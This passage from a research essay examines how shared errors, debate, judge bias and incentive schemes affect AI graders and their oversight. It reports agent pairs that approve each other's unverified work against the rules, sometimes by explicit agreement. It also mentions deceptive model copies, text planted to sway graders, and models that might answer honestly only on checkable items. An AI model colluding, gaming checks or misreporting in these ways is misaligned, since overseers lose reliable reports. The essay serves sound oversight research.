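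The best single model, DeepSeek V3, was right 82.42% of the time, compared with 82.93% for a simple majority vote and 83.43% for a vote weighted by confidence. The weighted vote got only 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone, and some of that difference may be luck because the questions came from just 703 markets. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time, but the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Kota's figures imply that all three models were wrong together on about 114 questions, compared with about 7 if their errors had been independent.

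Agreement was still informative. Unanimous answers were right 88.34% of the time, while two-to-one majorities were right only 57.82% of the time. Confidence helped separate right unanimous answers from wrong ones. The models agreed with above-median average confidence on 47% of all questions, and on those they were right 97.87% of the time, compared with 75.42% when they agreed with less confidence. Only about 12 of the 114 unanimous errors were in the confident group.

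Kota measured the 97.87% on the same questions used to set the confidence threshold, so the figure might be lower on new ones. The rule probably works partly by picking out easy questions, since the weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58.0% of questions about companies. So it is useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, but it doesn't help the models answer the hard ones.

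Some shared errors came from missing evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered "no". A careful person with those sources might have answered "no" too. Letting each model do its own search could reduce such errors.

Other errors came from a shared way of reading the evidence. In one case, the models had to judge whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. All three identified that the sources implied cuts of roughly $825 billion, but they answered "no" because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. Kalshi had settled the question as "yes". Adding a fourth model that read the evidence just as cautiously would have made the wrong answer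 look more certain.

### What the models did after a debate

In a second experiment, Kota had the models answer, read each other's reasoning and then answer again. Kota told them to change an answer only if they found a specific mistake or evidence they had overlooked. The majority answer in the final round was correct 76.11% of the time, a lower rate than any single model achieved in the first experiment. Kota attributes this to models switching from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had argued for confidently.

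Debate did spread some errors this way. The OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables, changed 26 right answers to wrong ones and only 16 wrong answers to right ones. In the first experiment, its errors were the least correlated with the others', while the DeepSeek and Meta models tended to fail together. When those two were wrong and the OpenAI model was right, it would have faced two similar arguments against its answer. A panel gains most from a member that makes different mistakes, but debate can lead that member to adopt the others' mistakes.

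But persuasion can't explain most of the drop. Across all three models, debate turned 45 right answers wrong and corrected 43 wrong ones, a net loss of 2 out of 3,567. The models were already right only about 76% of the time before they read each other's reasoning, compared with 82% in the first experiment. The first round of the debate used a different prompt, which is a more likely cause. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate didn't help on these questions, but not that it lowered accuracy by seven percentage points.

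The agreement that debate produced was poor evidence that the models were right. They initially disagreed on 187 questions. After reading each other's arguments, they agreed on 58 of these, and the agreed answer was right 56.9% of the time. On the 129 where they still disagreed, the majority answer was right 52.7% of the time.

### Agreement with a disputed vote

Kota could count errors because Kalshi had settled the questions separately. Wen and colleagues could only compare their models with the decisions of UMA's voters. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the voters most often, in 232 of 259 disputed markets (89.58%). A version of GPT-4o with built-in web search agreed least often, at 71.43%.

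DeepSeek's 89.58% match rate with UMA's voters could correspond to very different levels of accuracy. Suppose every market was a yes-or-no question and the voters were wrong in 26 of the 259. DeepSeek disagreed with the voters in 27 markets. If those 27 included all 26 of the voters' mistakes, DeepSeek was wrong only once, and its accuracy was 99.6%. If they included none of the mistakes, DeepSeek was wrong in all 27 and also repeated the voters' 26 mistakes, so its accuracy was 79.5%.

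The true figure depends on how often the model and the voters make the same mistakes. They read the same rules and much of the same news, so they may often be wrong together. Choosing the model with the highest match rate favours skill at predicting the voters, as does whitelisting proposers for their accuracy.

Kota's answer key also consists of decisions, made by Kalshi. But Wen and colleagues included only disputed markets, where the official answer is most open to doubt.

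### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

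The overlap can be even greater in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the vote could not identify which one. Some of this overlap may come from the questions rather than the models, since people also choose wrong options that look plausible.

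Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, even when different companies built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement they would expect from accuracy alone. For yes-or-no questions, their measure reduces to

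κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

More recent models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each model matched the benchmark's labels 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, but would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

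Wrong labels could account for part of this correlation. If a benchmark marks the wrong response as better, every judge that chooses correctly appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge makes independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs. The measured correlation between the judges' errors would be about 0.46, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference for a group of weaker judges, but those judges were wrong much more often. For very accurate models, a few bad labels can make up a large share of the apparent errors. In the audits of physics benchmarks, most of one model's apparent failures turned out to be faults in the questions, answer keys or scoring, which suggests that this possibility isn't remote.

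#### How a judge's own mistakes affect its grades

An LLM judge with no answer key tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underestimated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer wrong.

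These errors can reverse a ranking. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The researchers caution that this is a correlation. To prove that similarity causes the higher scores, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

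#### How much a larger panel adds

Researchers often express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of independent votes. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes their votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges can't raise this effective number above 1 divided by the average correlation, so at a correlation of 0.39 the limit is about 2.6.

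*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven families, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected if the errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and a third of the sentences came from those the annotators disagreed on most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that a minority of people would accept.

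A panel with few effective votes can still be worth using. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any one of them. Voting probably helps most when the judges are about equally good and least when one is much better than the rest, as with the questions on Colombian law.

Choosing more varied judges also has mixed results. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models with downloadable weights. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes on one benchmark, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for just GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second benchmark, about the safety of responses, the larger panel scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%.

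Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety may matter less than accuracy. If two graders wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that they both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two AI graders each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%, while halving the error rates instead lowers it to 4.2%. In one test, which used simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by 0.10, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

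### Looking for shared errors without an answer key

Disagreement among judges shows that at least one of them is wrong, but agreement does not rule out an error they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that averaging judges' scores does not remove a shared error. It also shows that detecting such an error requires an outside reference point or further assumptions in addition to the scores.

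A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Models were more often right when their answers were consistent, but the relationship was weak. In 77% of the science cases, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Asking repeatedly can reveal that a model is guessing, but not that it is making the same mistake each time.

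Logic can sometimes provide the outside reference point. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one must be true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models accept both statements, they share an error, and the evaluator knows this without working out which statement is false. For some pairs of models, as many as 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. The check could establish, without an answer key, that the figure was at least 11%.

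Checking whether a model contradicts itself when asked about a claim and its opposite finds only errors that lead to contradictions. If the correct answer is "smaller", a model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is consistent but wrong. Models trained to answer such pairs consistently will pass the check more often, whether or not they have become more accurate. The check also needs answers with a clear opposite, which many long answers don't have.

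### When judges see what others said

Graders can also become less independent if they see each other's work. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested a related situation, in which judges saw other participants' answers but not each other's ratings. A model answered a question, read responses attributed to six named people, and answered again. Six LLM judges then rated its second answer from 1 to 5, once without those responses and once with them.

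The responses influenced the answering model. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, a classifier estimated the probability that the final answer supported a particular false claim. This probability averaged 14.2% when the model saw no other responses. It rose to 32.6% when all six responses were wrong and fell to 9.0% when all six were right, so wrong responses had the larger effect.

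The judges' ratings of the same answer also changed. One judge, Mistral-7B, tended to rate an answer higher when the six responses were correct than when they were wrong. Four others, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, tended to do the reverse, and the sixth judge's ratings differed little. It isn't clear that these four were biased against agreeing with the group, because the analysis didn't account for whether the rated answer agreed with the six responses. A judge might reasonably give a higher rating to a correct answer that stands out among six wrong ones.

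When judges' ratings shift after they see someone else's response, averaging the ratings could hide the problem, because the shifts partly cancel. An evaluator can avoid this by having judges rate each answer before they see anyone else's response. Guerra and colleagues recommend collecting ratings both before and after, and reporting them separately for each judge.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests a situation closer to judges seeing each other's ratings. Its experiment presented work to judges as a revision, along with a supposed earlier score that was a random number below the passing mark. The paper concludes that such scores compromise a judge's independence. Because the judges also saw which attempt they were grading, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

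### Shared error and collusion

Graders collude when they coordinate their reports to raise their rewards or rig the result. They can also make the same error without contact, as Kota's models did in the first experiment when they all misread the Medicaid question. Keeping graders apart makes collusion harder but doesn't remove errors they already share. The deceptive copies in Qiu and colleagues' experiment never communicated either, yet their false answers supported one another.

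Messages between agents don't reliably show whether they are colluding. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents assigned to work together, and defined collusion as a group coordinating against the shared goal. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but often didn't carry out the plan. Investigators therefore need to check what agents do as well as what they write, and the same presumably applies to graders.

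In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had to check each other's work. The rules allowed them to approve work only on complete evidence, but many pairs came to approve it without that. Cahyono cites an earlier study by Shi and others in which this happened in 94% of runs across ten models.

Agents often kept approving each other's unverified work after the incentive ended. After Cahyono told them that rewards had stopped, pairs using three different models still did so in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds. When a new agent replaced one member of a pair and there was no reward, the new agent never approved unverified work, but its partner often still did. When rewards continued, the new pair frequently went back to approving each other's unverified work, even if the new agent was a different model.

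Cahyono counts any round in which both agents approved without the required evidence, whether or not they had coordinated, so not all of this fits a strict definition of collusion. Some pairs explicitly agreed to relax the rule, but pairs using GPT-6-Luna never did, and each of their agents may have learned separately that it benefited from approving. Some of the unverified work they approved may also have been fine.

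Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit in every pair. Making a proper check possible also worked. When Cahyono planted faulty work and gave agents that already had the habit access to the full evidence, they approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

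## How much checking against the truth is still needed?

An evaluator can catch errors or shortcuts that graders share by comparing some of their reports with trusted answers, but not by comparing the reports with one another. How many trusted answers the evaluator needs depends on how much effort careful work takes and how much the graders earn for it.

### The price of a spot check

Suppose careful grading costs a grader $1 in time and effort and raises her accuracy from 50% to 80%. The employer checks a random share p of the reports and pays $20 for each checked report that is correct. Unchecked reports earn a fixed fee whatever they say. On a checked report, care raises the grader's chance of getting the $20 by 30 percentage points, which is worth $6. Care therefore pays if 6p > 1, so the employer has to check more than one report in six. If care costs c and raises accuracy by g, and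 a checked correct report earns R, the condition is

p > c / (gR).

The table shows the share of reports that the employer must exceed, with g still at 30 points.

| Reward for a checked correct report | Care costs $1 | Care costs $3 | Care costs $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 33% | never enough | never enough |
| $20 | 17% | 50% | never enough |
| $100 | 3.3% | 10% | 20% |
| $500 | 0.7% | 2% | 4% |

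A larger reward reduces the number of checks needed without raising average pay. At the threshold, a careful grader earns an average of $2.67 per report from checks, whether the reward is $20 or $200. If an expert charges $100 for each trusted answer, checking costs $16.67 per report with the $20 reward and $1.67 with the $200 reward. But the grader collects the $200 reward on only about one report in 75, and many people would dislike such irregular pay. Some rewards, such as course marks, can't be increased.

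The employer has to check more reports if the trusted answers contain mistakes. If 10% of them are wrong, independently of the grader's mistakes, being careful raises her chance of matching them by only 24 points, and the share of reports the employer must check rises from 17% to 21%. A partly informative shortcut has a larger effect. If a grader could be right 65% of the time by looking only at an answer's length, being careful would add only 15 points, and the employer would have to check a third of the reports.

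Graders also mustn't know which items the employer will check. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that planted questions with known answers are vulnerable to collusion, presumably because graders can compare notes and identify the planted ones. The employer can avoid this by choosing which items to check after the graders have submitted their reports.

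### Can peer prediction reduce the number of checks?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that checking a few reports and scoring the rest by peer prediction can require more checking than using spot checks alone.

In Gao and colleagues' model, a grader can either put effort into learning something about an item's quality or effortlessly observe a cue that is unrelated to quality but the same for every grader. The mechanism is designed without knowledge of how either kind of information is distributed, so it can't distinguish reports of one from reports of the other. The paper uses this to prove that, for any such mechanism without trusted answers, there are situations in which every grader earns more by reporting the cue than by doing honest work. The proof takes two kinds of information that the mechanism could elicit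 and assumes that the less rewarding one is the one that takes effort to get.

They then compare two ways of paying for reports that aren't checked against trusted answers. One pays a fixed fee, as in the example above, and the other scores the reports by peer prediction. Suppose reporting the cue is an equilibrium that would pay more than honesty even if effort were free and nobody checked anything. Then the peer-prediction scheme needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best-paying equilibrium as the fixed-fee scheme needs to make it a dominant strategy. Under fairly natural conditions, this result applied to every peer-prediction mechanism they knew of that works without advance knowledge.

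Suppose the employer scores unchecked reports with Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, which subtracts agreement across different tasks, and pays $5 per point. The employer still pays $20 for each checked report that is correct. Honest graders earn 0.18 points per unchecked report. Graders who all report length earn 0.50 points if half of the answers are long and they always agree on which ones. The table gives the share of reports that the employer must check.

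| What the employer wants | Spot checks alone | With peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty pays if the other graders are honest | 17% | 2% |
| Everyone earns more when all are honest than when all report length | 17% | 34% |
| Honesty pays even if all the others report length | 17% | 41% |

Adding peer prediction therefore helps a lot if graders already expect each other to be honest, but hurts if they might settle on the cue. Gao and colleagues' theorem covers the second case. An employer who is confident that graders won't coordinate on a shortcut could reasonably choose the 2%.

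#### Later replies

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that the theorem depends on restrictive assumptions. It fixes the payment for a checked report, although a larger payment would reduce the number of checks. It adds up pay task by task, although a tournament that ranks graders by total score can motivate them for less money. It also assumes that graders who make no effort all see the same cue. They add that the theorem applies only where peer prediction on its own already favours the cue, so it is unsurprising that peer prediction doesn't help there.

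One proposed measure of a mechanism is the share of reports an employer would have to check to motivate graders equally well. In one simulation, 50 graders each handled 50 tasks with four possible answers, and the employer paid them by rank. For sustaining a moderately high level of effort, mechanisms based on mutual information were equivalent to checking slightly less than 50% of the tasks, and simple output agreement was equivalent to checking more than 60%. Kong's determinant score did poorly because it was so noisy.

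These would be large savings, but the simulated graders always reported what they saw, and graders who made no effort guessed independently. The simulation therefore left out the easily judged cue on which Gao and colleagues' argument rests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues concede that such cues are common and that the criticism may be strong. For example, it's much easier to judge whether a chatbot's reply sounds authoritative than whether it is true. Gao and colleagues' 2019 journal version, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, dropped the original's subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse".

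Another reply is to try to make the cue harmless. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine, and someone who knows the answer also knows what most people will guess. Their mechanisms let graders report both their own answer and what a less careful grader would say, and pay more for the information that is harder to get. A careful grader can then earn money for predicting the cue without having to report it as her verdict. This requires careful graders to know what careless ones believe, which is plausible for grammar or length. The designer also has to know which information is more valuable, or infer it from many tasks.

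Gao and colleagues describe a third design, by Luca de Alfaro and others, that arranges graders in layers. The employer checks only the top layer, and scores graders in each lower layer against those above them. The checks keep the top graders honest, so the next layer does best by being honest too, and so on down. If a tenth of the graders are in the top layer, an employer who checks a little over one in six of their reports checks about one in 60 overall. Graders have to know which layer they are in, and those at the bottom have to trust that the incentives work all the way up.

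### Other ways to settle the answer

#### Waiting for the outcome

If events will eventually reveal the answer, the employer can wait and score every report. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested AI agents on Polymarket questions for this reason. It argues that the outcomes of these questions don't depend on a judge, and that the answers can't be in a model's training data if the events happen after that data was collected. A developer can therefore shorten the wait by using events that have already happened but are too recent to be in the training data.

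Even when an event is public, somebody has to read the evidence and apply the rules. UMA's voters do this for disputed Polymarket questions, so the claim that no judge is involved is too strong. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses an AI agent to screen out questions that an AI agent couldn't settle clearly. This makes the answers more reliable but the test less representative of questions that are hard to settle.

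#### Appeal to a trusted reviewer

Liu and colleagues propose having a trusted reviewer look at a vote only if someone appeals, which requires far fewer trusted decisions than random checks. Many disputes are about premature proposals, which voters can usually handle, and the threat of review may be enough to deter the rest.

But if nobody notices an error, nobody appeals, while a random check can still catch it. Liu and colleagues' condition assumes that someone always appeals a false result. If this happens with probability r, attackers expect to lose only that fraction of the stake they put at risk, and the stake behind a vote must be at least

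W = π / (αr),

where π is the gain from a false result and α the share of votes needed to control it. If only half of all false results lead to an appeal, the $1.54 million of stake needed against a $1 million gain at UMA's threshold becomes $3.08 million.

#### Letting users choose

In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) explains why a voting program can't correct a corrupted vote. Suppose 80% of voters choose B. They may be honest and the other 20% attackers, or they may have been bribed to hide that the true answer is A. The program receives the same votes in both cases. People outside it may know which case is real, so Buterin proposes splitting the system into two copies, one for each answer, and letting users decide which to keep using. Augur's fork works on the same principle.

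Doing this for every question would exhaust the users, so he makes it a last resort. Voters normally earn P for joining the majority. For an hour after the vote, anyone can deposit 50P to raise an alarm and force a split. The person who raised the alarm loses the deposit in the copy that accepts the original answer, but in the other copy she takes a large reward from the voters who were wrong. If the majority votes for a falsehood, a voter earns P by joining it, nothing by only voting for the truth, and 55P by voting for the truth and raising the alarm. If users always move to the true copy, nobody gains by supporting a falsehood, and honesty is the only equilibrium.

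Buterin acknowledges that some users, including automated ones, can't determine which copy is right. He suggests that they follow the copy whose token has the higher price, since the market reflects what informed users think. That works for his example, the temperature in San Francisco. It helps little with a theoretical physics calculation that almost nobody can check, because the price then contains little information about which copy is right.

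#### Using the last forecast as the answer

A self-resolving prediction market pays forecasters without anyone ever learning the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each one, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The final forecast, r, then serves as the answer. A forecaster who moved the market from probability q₀ to q₁ receives

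r log(q₁ / q₀) + (1 − r) log[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)].

Suppose the market gives an AI's answer a 50% chance of being correct, and a grader whose checks are right 80% of the time judges it correct. She honestly reports 80%. She earns 0.40 if the final forecast is 95% and loses 0.64 if it is 20%. If she had repeated the 50%, she would have earned nothing. Everyone therefore earns zero in an uninformative equilibrium where they all repeat the same forecast.

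She might exaggerate to influence the final forecast. To prevent this, the last k forecasters receive a flat fee, so every scored forecaster is followed by at least k people who add their own information before the final forecast is used to score her. Her report affects the final forecast less when these people know more. In the example, the gap between her own belief and the final forecast she expects is at most 0.94 × 0.8ᵏ, which falls below one percentage point when k is 21. If graders are right only 60% of the time, k has to be 149. The gap doesn't always need to be that small, because a forecaster has few lies to choose from when each check can only come out "right" or "wrong". By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, k = 6 is then enough to make honesty strictly better in both cases.

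Honesty is then an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, care only about average pay and share a prior, and if their information is independent once the truth is known. The independence assumption is the most worrying for AI graders, whose errors are often strongly correlated. If all the forecasters share a misconception, the later ones won't correct the earlier ones, and the final forecast will repeat the mistake. The proof also leaves out the effort of gathering information, which spot checks are meant to address.

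*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the last forecaster has a lot of power because she determines everyone else's pay. She earns a flat fee, so she has no financial reason to be careful. The random ending makes it hard to know whom to bribe, but a forecaster with a stake in the answer might still lie. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that the employer could put trusted people in the last k places. That would solve the problem, but it requires trusted judges again.

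They report no test of the mechanism and call for experiments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that a market of this kind is a bubble, because nothing outside it gives its contracts a value. The review also describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, which correctly predicted 75% of the results. But the traders had expected the replications to decide their pay, so this doesn't show how people behave when they know that no outside result will decide it.

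### When nobody can check the hardest items

Spot checks give a grader a reason to be careful only on items she thinks the employer might check. If she can recognise the questions that are too hard for anyone to check, she knows her answers to them won't be checked, and no reward for passing a check, however large, gives her a reason to be careful on them. The same limit applies to measuring accuracy. If 300 randomly chosen reports contain no errors, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but only for the kind of item in the sample.

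*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two options for tasks that people can't supervise directly. Developers can break the tasks into parts that people can supervise, or they can train a model on easier tasks and trust that its good performance carries over. An evaluator can apply the second option to grading by choosing the method that works best on questions with known answers. This assumes that whatever makes the method accurate on those questions also holds for the rest.

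#### Labels that predict one another

The most encouraging evidence comes from unsupervised elicitation, which tries to get a model to apply what it already knows without giving it any correct answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a set of examples, such as claims to mark true or false, and search for the labels that fit together best. Their score for a set of labels is

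α × (sum of log-probabilities) − (number of contradictions),

where each log-probability measures how well the model can predict one label from all the others, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if the score improves. This resembles peer prediction, except that one model produces all the reports.

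The researchers then trained the model on its own labels and compared it with one trained on labels from an answer key or from people.

| Task | Key or human labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

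The last task comes closest to supervision beyond human ability, because the people who tried it were right only 60% of the time. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet this way. It did about as well on average as one trained with human labels, though worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model scored the assistants, so that comparison also depends on a judge.

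*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers the explanation that a model trained on a huge amount of text already has good expectations about which answers go together, and that searching for coherent labels elicits these expectations. By the same reasoning, a misconception common in the text could also be coherent.

The method can find only concepts that stand out to the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, where the poem that mentioned the sun counted as "better". The model had no way to infer this preference, and its labels were no better than random guesses. The researchers say people still have to check whether a model has interpreted a concept as intended.

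#### Tests under harder conditions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test questions are too convenient because truth is often their most noticeable feature, right and wrong examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They removed these conveniences one at a time. In place of Wen, Ankner and colleagues' exact method, they tested one that needs less computation and that earlier work had found about as accurate. They also tested methods that read a model's internal activity and methods trained on easy questions.

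When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Nearly all the methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. An easy cue again took the place of the truth, this time in a single model that has no incentive to coordinate with anyone. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about mathematics, so their confidence didn't reveal which questions lacked a factual answer.

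One result supports trusting easy questions. Researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity as the model read statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used the classifier to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the classifier ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. No other unsupervised or easy-to-hard method exceeded 75% when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. With an 8-billion-parameter model, however, the figure was only 67%, and an evaluator could not have predicted the difference from the number comparisons alone.

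Combining methods, or adding easy labelled questions to an unsupervised method, helped in some of Canavan and colleagues' tests but not reliably. They warn that failures could go unnoticed, because the tasks that most need these methods have no labels to check the results against.

An evaluator can reduce this risk by testing the assumption on the hardest questions that specialists can still answer. She would choose a method using easier questions, then check whether it stays accurate on harder ones and on different subjects, including some questions with a misleading cue planted in them. If accuracy falls steadily as the questions get harder, she shouldn't trust the method on questions that specialists can't answer. If it stays accurate, that is some evidence that it will work on those questions too, but this remains untested. The evidence is weaker if the model can tell which questions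 people are able to check, since it could answer only those honestly. Canavan and colleagues' experiments didn't cover models that deliberately interfere with the method.

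## Which lessons carry over to the oversight of AI?

AI graders resemble token voters in some ways that matter for security and differ in others. The answers in the table's last column are inferences from separate evidence about votes and about models.

| Token vote | AI graders | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits that voters can lose | Reward during training | Partly: reward changes a model, but only while it is training |
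| Separate people | Copies of one model | No: extra copies add few independent opinions |
| Secret ballots | Isolated model runs | Mostly: isolation is easier to enforce, but shared errors remain |
| Bribes | Offers between agents | Partly: agents can trade favours, but have no clear price |
| Voters who hold bets | Graders that gain from a verdict | Yes, though a model's interests are harder to see |
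| Appeals | Human audit | Yes, if the auditor can judge the answer |

Slashing works on a token voter because she wants to keep her money. A model in training has no money to lose, but reward changes the model directly, making it more likely to produce the kinds of reports that were rewarded. Developers therefore don't need deposits. Where training compares several responses to the same question, scoring a good report 1 and a bad one −1 has the same effect as scoring them 2 and 0. But once training ends, reward no longer changes the model. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes a pilot in which models bet a fictional currency on whether other models will answer correctly. A model loses nothing of value when it loses this currency, so any effect must come from how the model has learned to respond to talk of winning and losing.

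Weighting votes by deposit stops a voter from gaining influence by opening more accounts. A panel of models has no such protection, because anyone can get a thousand verdicts by running one model a thousand times. An evaluator should count model families instead of runs, but even different families share many errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

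Secrecy is easier to achieve with models than with token voters, who can prove how they voted and, at UMA, discuss disputes on Discord. An evaluator can run each grader in a separate session where it can't see the others' verdicts or publish its own. This prevents graders from persuading each other but doesn't remove errors they already share.

An isolated grader can't receive offers from other graders, but it has to read the answer it is grading, which may contain text meant to influence it. Such text is probably the closest thing to a bribe that most AI graders will encounter. The arithmetic of the p + epsilon attack doesn't carry over, because the attack depends on a believable promise of money to someone who can spend it. Agents that work together repeatedly can trade favours instead of money, as some of Cahyono's pairs did when they agreed to relax the checking rule.

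The lesson about conflicts of interest carries over most directly. The proofs for peer prediction don't cover graders with a stake in the verdict. A model might have such a stake if its training rewarded it for the success of the system it now grades. Excluding such a grader is easier than excluding a UMA voter, because the evaluator knows which model produced each verdict. Discovering the conflict may be harder, because there is no record of a model's goals like the blockchain's record of bets.

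At UMA, a trader who would lose money from a false outcome has a reason to appeal it. Usually nobody loses money when an AI grader accepts a wrong answer, so the evaluator must either have people audit answers at random or reward someone for objecting.

### Does training find the honest equilibrium?

Qiu and colleagues argue that training on their mechanism's scores gives models an incentive to converge on honest and informative answers, because honesty is an equilibrium of the mechanism. But proving that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't show that training will reach it.

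The earlier example of graders who report an answer's length shows why. Suppose Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism pays the graders, and a share x of all reports follows length instead of quality. An honest report earns 0.18 if the peer is honest and nothing if the peer reports length, so it averages 0.18(1 − x). A report on length averages 0.45x. Length pays more when

x > 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.45) ≈ 0.29.

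If training reinforces whichever reports get more reward, the graders become honest when fewer than 29% of their reports initially follow length. Above 29%, they all end up reporting length. Honesty is an equilibrium in both cases, so proving that it is one doesn't help a developer predict whether training will produce honest graders.

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two agents that judge a series of tasks and learn from the payments they receive under a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism. For each task, each agent sees a signal of 0 or 1. It can report its signal honestly, reverse it, always report 1 or always report 0.

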